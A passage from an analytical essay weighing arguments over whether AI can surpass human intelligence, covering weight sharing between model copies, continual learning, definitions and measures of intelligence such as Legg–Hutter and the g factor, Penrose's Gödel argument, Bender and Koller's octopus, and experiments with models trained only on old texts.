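Going from 100 copies to 1,000 makes training more than five times faster, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts training time by about 8% and uses nine times as much data and computation.

A million copies would not learn a million times as fast as one, but the limit on the speedup isn't fixed. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size differed enormously between tasks and grew as a model improved during training. More varied data should also raise it, because the copies' proposals then differ more and averaging has more noise to remove. Hinton's example of thousands of copies studying thousands of different datasets is therefore a favourable case. Engineers can also use extra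 machines to train a larger model instead of running more copies of the same one.

### Whether copies learn while people use them

Hinton often makes the sharing sound immediate. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique in OhmyNews, quotes him comparing it to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. The critique argues that today's chatbots don't learn from their users in this way. Developers do most of the training before they release a version, and its weights then stay the same. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually reading stored notes from earlier conversations.

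The critique is right that the sharing Hinton describes happens during training, inside a developer's data centres, and not among the copies that talk to the public. Two of its other objections are weaker. The first is that copies on different hardware may produce slightly different results because of rounding, but engineers can remove small differences by reloading the same weights. The second concerns what happens if one copy's update would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Ordinary training resolves such conflicts at every step by averaging the updates.

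For deployed copies to learn as they work, developers would need continual learning, a way to add knowledge to a model over time without damaging what it has already learned. A major obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on new knowledge can damage old knowledge because the same weights store both.

Researchers were still working on this in late 2026. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a proposal from Google researchers to give models periods of "sleep". While awake, the model holds new information in a short-term memory. During sleep, it stops taking input and moves that information into small added modules, which avoids overwriting its existing weights. It also practises on examples it generates itself. This could reduce forgetting, but it might make Hinton's kind of sharing harder, because if every copy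 added its own modules, the copies would no longer have matching weights to average.

A team at Georgia Tech tested Synapse, a method for updating a model's knowledge in which another model writes practice articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about new events. The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, so no model could have seen them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about these events correctly after Synapse, against 54% with a competing method. Updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and the team had not yet tested Synapse for continuously updating a model with real news.

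In a preprint, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities went further and let a model edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

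None of these experiments had many working copies pool what they learned from their users. They suggest that researchers are making some progress toward Hinton's scenario, but that AI systems did not work that way in 2026.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

Even if copies could share everything instantly, the result would be a machine that knows a great deal, whereas Hinton's conclusion is about intelligence. Hinton (2024) drew a related distinction in *Banquet speech*, telling the Nobel audience that this kind of AI was better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning.

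Hinton's more recent claims are about understanding as well as knowledge. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he told a science festival in Tenerife that AI will understand things people never can, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. Copying and sharing give this claim little support. If ten thousand rats could pool everything they had learned, they would know their way around many mazes, but there is no reason to think they would discover prime numbers.

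Hinton separately argues that language models could learn to reason better. As Fortune (2026) reports his argument, a model can reason from its beliefs to a new conclusion and find that it contradicts another belief. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, so the model can train on it without new data. Hinton thinks language models could become "hugely smarter" this way, and he says that Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, agrees.

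This argument relies on premise 2 much more directly, because the extra energy would be used for more reasoning as well as for more copies. Such reasoning should work best in mathematics, where a program can check each step of a proof. Elsewhere, a contradiction shows that at least one belief is false but not which one, and a model could restore consistency by giving up the true belief and keeping the false one. The model would often need outside evidence, such as an experimental result, to tell which is which.

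## The objection that intelligence has no agreed meaning or single scale

When Hinton predicts that language models could become "hugely smarter", he assumes that a machine can have more intelligence than a person. Critics object in three ways. Some say that nobody can define intelligence, so the claim that machines will exceed it is meaningless. Others say that intelligence is a collection of abilities with no common scale, so no one can combine them to rank machines against people. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that human intelligence is specialised, so people are wrong to call it general.

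### Whether a comparison needs a definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), who want to measure machine intelligence, begin their definition in *Universal Intelligence* by conceding that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". Definitions of AGI have also changed with the technology. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

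Sometimes people have raised the standard instead. They regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it, and then decided that it didn't require much intelligence. If people can redefine intelligence after every result, no result could show that a machine had exceeded human intelligence. The disagreement in 2026 was wide enough for this to be a worry. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by four researchers who think that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist, while LeCun thinks that even people don't have general intelligence.

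But people can often measure something before they can define it. They used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists had a good theory of temperature. A critic could answer that thermometers mostly agreed with one another, whereas tests of intelligence might not, which is the objection that intelligence has no single scale.

A better reply is to avoid the word "intelligence" and list the tasks people care about, such as diagnosing an illness, proving a theorem, running a company or comforting a friend, then check whether a machine does each of them better than the best person. If it did, a critic could still deny that the machine was intelligent, but the comparison would settle most of what people wanted to know. Writing the list in advance would also prevent anyone from changing the standard later. However, the claim would cover only the tasks on the list, and people would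 have to agree on what counts as doing some of them well.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to the concept of superintelligence for a different reason. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and they distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change the world. According to one summary of the paper, they think this distinction makes superintelligence an incoherent concept, because human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence.

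A doctor with a library, a laboratory and a computer can do much more than the same doctor in an empty room, so it matters which people a machine is compared with. The comparison is still meaningful, because anyone can specify which tools the people get. Genewein and colleagues, for example, give their human experts the technology of 2010.

### Many abilities and no common scale

A list of tasks doesn't specify how to combine the results. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, Kelly says there is no scientific evidence that animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel fall in an order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does badly at much else. Kelly thinks AI systems will also exceed people in many ways, but no single system will do better at everything. He points out that after 200 years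 of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more precise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Suppose researchers sort all mental work into types of task, weight each type by importance, test a system on all of them and combine the results into one score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that somebody else could always choose different but equally sensible weights and get a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others, which is the kind of system whose score depends most on the weights.

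*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Its author compares himself with major-league centre fielders. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is better than he is at all of them, so nobody needs a formula for combining the skills to see that they play the position better.

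If a machine scores higher than a person on every ability in a set, it has the higher total however the abilities are weighted, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. So the objection fails against a machine that is better at everything. But that is a very demanding standard. If a machine had an independent 99% chance of beating people on each task, it would have about a 37% chance of beating them on all of 100 tasks, and about a 0.004% chance on all of 1,000. This may be why definitions of superintelligence tend to say "virtually all" domains.

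A machine with a few weaknesses can still score higher overall than a person under most reasonable weightings of their abilities. Suppose the machine scores 90, 90 and 40 on three abilities, and the person scores 60 on each. If the third ability has weight w, the machine's total is 90(1 − w) + 40w, which is more than the person's 60 whenever w is below 60%. If the machine's weakest score rises from 40 to 55, its total is higher unless the third ability counts for at least about 86%.

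Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible metric. Nearly everyone's weighting of abilities would produce that ranking, even though no weighting is uniquely correct. The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a machine is slightly more intelligent than people, or exactly twice as intelligent, and much weaker against the claim that it is far ahead on nearly everything.

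A commenter on the CITP post pointed out that psychologists have no complete list of the skills that make up intelligence, whereas baseball coaches know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively. A machine could therefore beat people on every ability researchers had thought to test and still lack one they had overlooked.

### The supersized-machines parody

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody released on 1 April, claims to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It takes seven common arguments against superhuman AI and replaces intelligence with size. In one, it asks whether "human-level largeness" means the same height as a person, the same volume, the same weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. It concludes that the prediction of supersized machines is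 meaningless, because there are infinitely many ways to measure largeness and people who talk about such machines don't have a particular one in mind.

The joke works because a cargo ship is plainly larger than a person. Like the baseball example, it shows that the argument "there are many measures, therefore nothing can be greater" is invalid, whatever quality is being compared. The analogy with intelligence holds to that extent.

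The comparison with physical size also fails in other ways. Height, volume and weight have agreed units, so people who measure the same object get the same answer. They are also related by geometry. If one object is twice as tall as another of the same shape and material, it has eight times the volume and weight. Something much larger than a person in one of these ways is therefore likely to be larger in the others. Nobody knows of a comparable law that would make a system with ten times a person's skill at chess any better at comforting a friend, so researchers have to test whether mental abilities rise together.

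Garfinkel and colleagues parody the claim that people with enough tools and helpers can do anything a machine can. They jokingly argue that people already have unlimited largeness because they can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders. The parody is fair if the question is about a person alone, but less fair if it is about what a society with tools can achieve.

They also mock the argument that a human and a machine together must always be larger than the machine alone. This is true of size, because sizes add up, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine can be larger than a human. It may not be true of intelligence, since a grandmaster who overrules a modern chess program will usually make its play worse. Genewein and colleagues considered counting a system as superintelligent when it performed about equally well with or without help from a large group of people. They decided against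 it, partly because this bar could be much higher than the one they chose if people could keep improving their own abilities by using AI.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. On a podcast, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. For example, he said people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his explanation of why people don't notice their limits, which is that they are general in the problems they can imagine, "but there's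 a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but said that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. In response to the chess example, he said it was remarkable that people had invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

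LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play at a much higher level.

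Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of facts, and the rule can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, or about 10^308. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no brain or computer could store all the rules. But a person could write down any one of them as a table with 1,024 rows and then follow it. LeCun is right that people can master hardly any of the rules, and Hassabis is right that for a problem this small they could learn whichever one they were given.

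With a million facts instead of ten, most rules would need a table too large for anything in the universe to hold. Neither people nor machines can learn those rules, so this kind of limit has little bearing on whether machines could surpass people.

Hassabis's standard has a different weakness, which is that it would also count an ordinary laptop as general. With the right program and unlimited time and memory, a laptop could learn anything computable. If both a person and a laptop are general, the difference between them is how much each can learn with the time and memory it actually has.

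Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. LeCun's objection to the word "general" is therefore compatible with the idea that machines could exceed people. If human abilities cover only a small part of what is possible, machines have more room to do better.

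Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one undivided system should try to do everything. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Kelly similarly argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so an all-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. But a machine doesn't have to match the best conceivable specialist in every field to surpass people, because people don't match those specialists either. A machine could also contain specialists. If it had a thousand times the computing capacity needed for a single skill, it could devote that much capacity to each of a thousand skills. Many large models already use only a subset of their weights for each piece of work, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite this as evidence that breadth depends on specialisation inside the system.

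### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Both sides of this argument appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every search method performs the same on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning.

For example, suppose a system is given three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-digit sequences. Each of the eight possible openings, such as 0, 0, 0, is followed by a 0 in one sequence and a 1 in another. Any fixed rule for predicting the fourth digit is right about one of those two, so every rule gets exactly eight of the 16 sequences right, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or break.

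Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at literally everything, and the theorems support this, but they don't show that intelligence stops at the human level. Averaged over all problems, people also do no better than a coin flip, yet a person can still do better than a coin flip at medicine. Most of the problems in that average have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. A system suited to the patterns in the world can do better than one that isn't on any number of real tasks.

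Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This assumes that every task needs its own share. But learning one task can help with others, as when a student uses algebra in physics, economics and engineering. It can also make a network worse at another task, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge both effects. Experiments are needed to determine which matters more.

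### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without assuming that people are the standard. Their measure averages over every problem that a computer could in principle pose, as the no-free-lunch theorems do over their problems, but it gives more weight to simpler ones. This is enough to stop every system from getting the same score. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every μ in E.

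- π is the agent, which means the system under test. It receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, meaning a task or a world that responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
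- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the same lever always gives a reward. In the second, the winning lever alternates between left and right. The third is a maze. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Real programs would need far more bits, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

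| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | All-rounder's reward | Maze specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever pays | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Levers alternate | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The all-rounder scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the specialist scores 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.475. The all-rounder is therefore more intelligent by this measure, despite being much worse at mazes.

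That result depends on the reference machine. A programming language with a built-in command for mazes might describe the maze in one bit and need three for the single lever. The weights of those two environments would then swap, and the specialist would win with 0.6625 to the all-rounder's 0.5. Changing the machine can alter complexities only by a limited amount, because any general-purpose machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length. Mathematicians often treat the choice as unimportant for this reason, but an interpreter just 100 bits long could change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitably contrived reference machine can make nearly any agent look intelligent or stupid.

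*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, as a reason for the simplicity weighting. The Legg–Hutter measure is one elegant way to choose the weights, but other people could reasonably choose differently, so it doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

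An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter designed before he and Legg defined the measure, gets the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and initially gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It won't get the highest reward in every environment, but no agent can get a higher weighted average across them.

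Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute what it does. Finding the shortest program that produces an environment requires knowing which shorter candidates eventually finish and which run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. The score can't be computed either, for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the score can only be approached in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test, though the paper also reports trying a prototype on several simple agents.

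Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure because no finite system could do well across so many environments. This is a fair reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but it isn't a reason to reject the scale. Physicists, for example, use a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero, even though nothing can reach it.

The theory also bears on premise 2, because researchers have designed algorithms that get closer to AIXI as they get more compute. On this definition, then, more computation can produce more intelligence, with no ceiling at the human level. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady improvements. AIXI is the upper limit of intelligence on this definition, but the theory doesn't show how close to that limit a system could get with the compute people can obtain.

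### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of weights matters less if abilities tend to rise together, as they do in people. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a general factor, g, explained this. Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. On a varied set of mental tests, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people. Legg and Hutter describe a fair degree of agreement among psychologists that the standard tests all measure about the same thing, and that the results are stable and predict how well people do academically. They add that experts still disagree about whether these tests measure all of intelligence or only part of it.

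IQ scores would be a poor way to extend this to machines, because an IQ is a rank. Test designers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 130 means scoring two standard deviations above the average person. Fewer than one person in 70 billion should reach an IQ of 200, and no test could be checked against people that rare. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a more basic problem. People who do well on IQ puzzles are likely to be good at many other things, but that correlation comes from one species. Language models already do better than the average person on some of these tests, but that doesn't show whether they have the other abilities.

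Researchers have therefore looked for a common factor among AI models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared the scores of dozens of public language models on standard benchmarks and found that a single dimension captured nearly 80% of the variation. But in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues concluded that three factors explained the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

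These studies show that language models differ mostly along one or a few dimensions, which would be surprising if Kelly is right that intelligence is a large number of separate abilities. But a common factor can also appear because the test-takers differ in something that raises every score. If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged four to sixteen, the scores would be strongly correlated, because older children do better at everything. Language models differ enormously in size and training, so differences in compute could produce a common factor in the same way. Consistent with this, Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

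This explanation supports premise 2, since it means that extra compute raises many abilities at once. But it doesn't put people and machines on the same scale. The benchmarks mostly cover text, mathematics and code, so they cannot show whether the same factor extends to physical skill, social judgement or learning on the job. A model could also improve on its own main dimension for a long time and still be worse than people at something that dimension barely affects.

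Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make the comparison with people directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For a list of abilities, they went to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results and which places many specific abilities under a smaller number of broad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues used ten:

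- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each counts for 10% of the total. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, at a little under 60%. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the same weakness that prevents deployed copies from learning in the way Hinton describes.

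The test replaces an argument about a word with questions that researchers can answer, and it uses abilities that psychologists had identified before companies began promoting chatbots. Its total score still depends on how the abilities are weighted. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get 90%, even if the tenth was memory and the system forgot every conversation once it ended. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is too narrow because it leaves out everything people cannot do. The scale also stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so it could show that a machine had caught up with people but not how far it had surpassed them.

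## The objection that scale cannot supply what machines lack

GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories may reflect a gap that engineers will close in a few years. Many critics think such gaps reflect a deeper problem. They argue that nobody knows what principles the brain works on, so nobody can say that machines use the same ones, and that making a machine bigger won't turn it into a mind if it uses the wrong ones.

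The best-known analogy for this objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He compared researchers who saw their early programs as progress towards human intelligence with the first man to climb a tree, who could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon and can report steady gains, but only until he reaches the top of the tree.

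Dreyfus thought that skilled people don't follow rules. An experienced driver sees at once what matters on a busy street because of habits that come from having a body and living among other people. The programs of the 1960s followed explicit rules, and each added rule required further rules to decide when it applied. He was largely right about that method, which the field later abandoned for most purposes, but he was less reliable on what machines would achieve. His 1965 paper was scathing about chess programs, and the chess program Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

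The tree comparison is persuasive because everyone knows roughly how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. In AI, nobody knows how far a method can go or how far it needs to go, so neither steady progress nor the comparison proves whether it will go far enough.

Ignorance about the brain doesn't refute premise 1 either, because the premise is that machines *can* run the brain's principles, not that today's machines do. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, cites an estimate that the fifty fastest supercomputers in 2017 together had about enough power to simulate a brain, but he says nobody could do it because nobody understood how the brain works. To refute premise 1, a critic has to name something in the brain that no machine could have. Most of the proposed ingredients are only things that today's machines lack and wouldn't gain from greater scale, which counts against premise 2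 instead.

### Processes that no computer can carry out

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose is one of the few who dispute premise 1. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm could establish. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a similar argument in 1961.

Both rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could mechanically derive theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, then F cannot prove G, which means that G is true. The argument then runs:

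1. Suppose that some consistent system F captures everything a mathematician can prove.
2. F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So F doesn't capture everything she can prove, and neither does any other system.

The standard answer, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that step 3 is unjustified. The mathematician knows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical thinking. It would be enormously complicated, and she has no way to check that it is consistent. It may not be, since mathematicians sometimes accept proofs that turn out to be wrong. Turing made a related point in 1947 when he said that a machine could not be both infallible and intelligent.

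Penrose's second book gives a version of the argument in which the mathematician is certain that her own reasoning is sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine, so the contradiction is no reason to think she isn't one.

Penrose's claim that the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes needs new physics, because a computer can simulate ordinary quantum systems, although often extremely slowly. He therefore proposes that quantum states collapse according to a theory not yet discovered, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that tiny protein tubes inside neurons use this kind of collapse. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states would last at most about 10^-13 seconds in a brain, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues dispute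 his assumptions.

Even if Penrose were right, machines might still surpass mathematicians. A machine that proved a thousand times as many new theorems as people did, but could never establish its own Gödel sentence, would be the better mathematician by any ordinary standard.

### Meaning and contact with the world

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Training on text alone gives the model no access to the things the words are about.

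They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how each of them replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. It can get through small talk, because small talk follows patterns. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

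One reply is that people who do live in the world wrote the text, so its patterns carry a lot of information about the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small version of this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it any information about the board. They could then work out from the network's internal activity which player held each square. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Bender could answer that the network still can't connect the moves to discs on a board. That may be true, but the network seems able to follow the rules without that connection.

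A language model is also trained on far more text than the octopus sees. The octopus has only two people's messages, while the model's training data includes a large part of the internet, with a lot of text about bears. Chatbots now routinely give sensible answers to the kind of practical question the octopus can't answer.

Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that learn from text alone, and they accept that a system with other sources, such as pictures, might learn some meaning. Developers now also train models on images, sound and the results of running computer programs. Bender and Koller's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that more text is enough, but not to think that machines cannot have contact with the world.

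### Forming new concepts

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines giving a super-smart AI in ancient Greece all human knowledge and asking it how to land on the moon. It would reply that the moon is a god. He worries that a system trained on what people have written will be stuck with the ideas people already have.

Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. Over thousands of years, people formed concepts such as force and causality from raw experience, and language models learn them already formed. A model might combine these concepts faster than any person and remember more of them, yet never add a new one. In that case, a single system might stall at around the level of AGI. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before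 Newton. They think such a model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the study, proposed the hypothesis. He argues that a computer's physical states stand for something only because an experiencing agent decides what they stand for. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends him, calls this agent a "mapmaker" and stresses that his main target is the claim that machines could be conscious. But a thermostat keeps a room warm even though its readings mean something only to people. Even if machines can't experience anything, it takes a further argument to show that they can't find useful new ways of dividing up the world.

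The objection also has to apply to machines without applying to people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody, human or machine, can learn a fundamentally new concept, because most or all concepts are innate. If he was right, people have no advantage over machines in this respect. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reject his view in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* and conclude that people do learn new concepts in an important sense. Critics of AI need that conclusion to be right, and they also need a reason why machines can't learn in the same way.

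Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, define the missing ability without mentioning experience. On their account, a new concept is worth having if it meets two conditions:

- It pays for itself. The length of its definition, plus the total length of the solutions that use it, must be less than the total length of the solutions without it. A concept that takes 50 bits to define and saves 10 bits per problem pays for itself after five problems.
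- It makes some problems solvable that were previously too hard to solve with the available amount of search.

The second condition shows why compute is a poor substitute for a good concept. Suppose the shortest solution to a problem consists of 60 yes-or-no choices. A machine searching blindly would have to try up to 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18. If a new concept cuts the solution to 30 choices, the machine would have to try at most 2^30, or about a billion. Without the concept, it would need about a billion times as much compute.

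Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics could look at five apples, seven chairs and three people and come up with the concept of number. They say that no current system does this, although they don't report a test. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found that a network trained only to label objects in photographs had units that responded to the number of dots in an image. This is some evidence of a first step, though it is much less than a concept the network could use for arithmetic.

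Cao and Yang also concede that a program called DreamCoder invents concepts in a narrow setting. It solves programming puzzles, turns recurring pieces of code into new commands, and uses those commands on later puzzles. People supply the puzzles and the test of success. Outside such a setting, a system would also have to judge which new concepts to keep, and showing that a concept such as entropy was worth having may take years of further work. Judging concepts seems harder than inventing them, and it is unclear how more compute would solve that problem.

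### Language models trained only on old texts

Failure in the pre-Newtonian case would not prove much, because no one person got from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity either. It took 228 years to get there from Newton's *Principia*, and many people did experiments along the way. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a fairer test, training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

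Researchers can't do this by telling a current model to forget what came later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. Researchers have to train a new model on old texts instead, and several teams have done so. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), describes the results so far as a long way from Einstein.

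Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to running the test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that led to modern physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books.

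Hla's test was too easy in one respect, because he knew which observations mattered, whereas physicists around 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. According to his model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he also used reinforcement learning to train one version to reason about observations that contradicted the physics it had learned. The test was also too hard, because the model had only 22 billion tokens of old text to learn from, while Meta used almost 700 times as many for Llama 3.

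A larger model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on such text could learn to write computer programs from a few examples. The models could do only the simplest tasks. In one, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly but steadily as the models got bigger. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford haven't reported whether talkie can make discoveries that were made after 1930.

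Old text also causes practical problems. Much of it comes from scans full of errors, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Modern information also gets into the training data through new prefaces and misdated documents, so talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model trained on old text came up with relativity, its makers would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training data.

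Other researchers test whether a model can find a law of nature in raw data instead of old texts. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it came up with a different wrong law for each system instead of one law of gravitation. This is better evidence for the abstraction barrier than Hla's result, because the model had suitable data and still missed the simple rule behind it.

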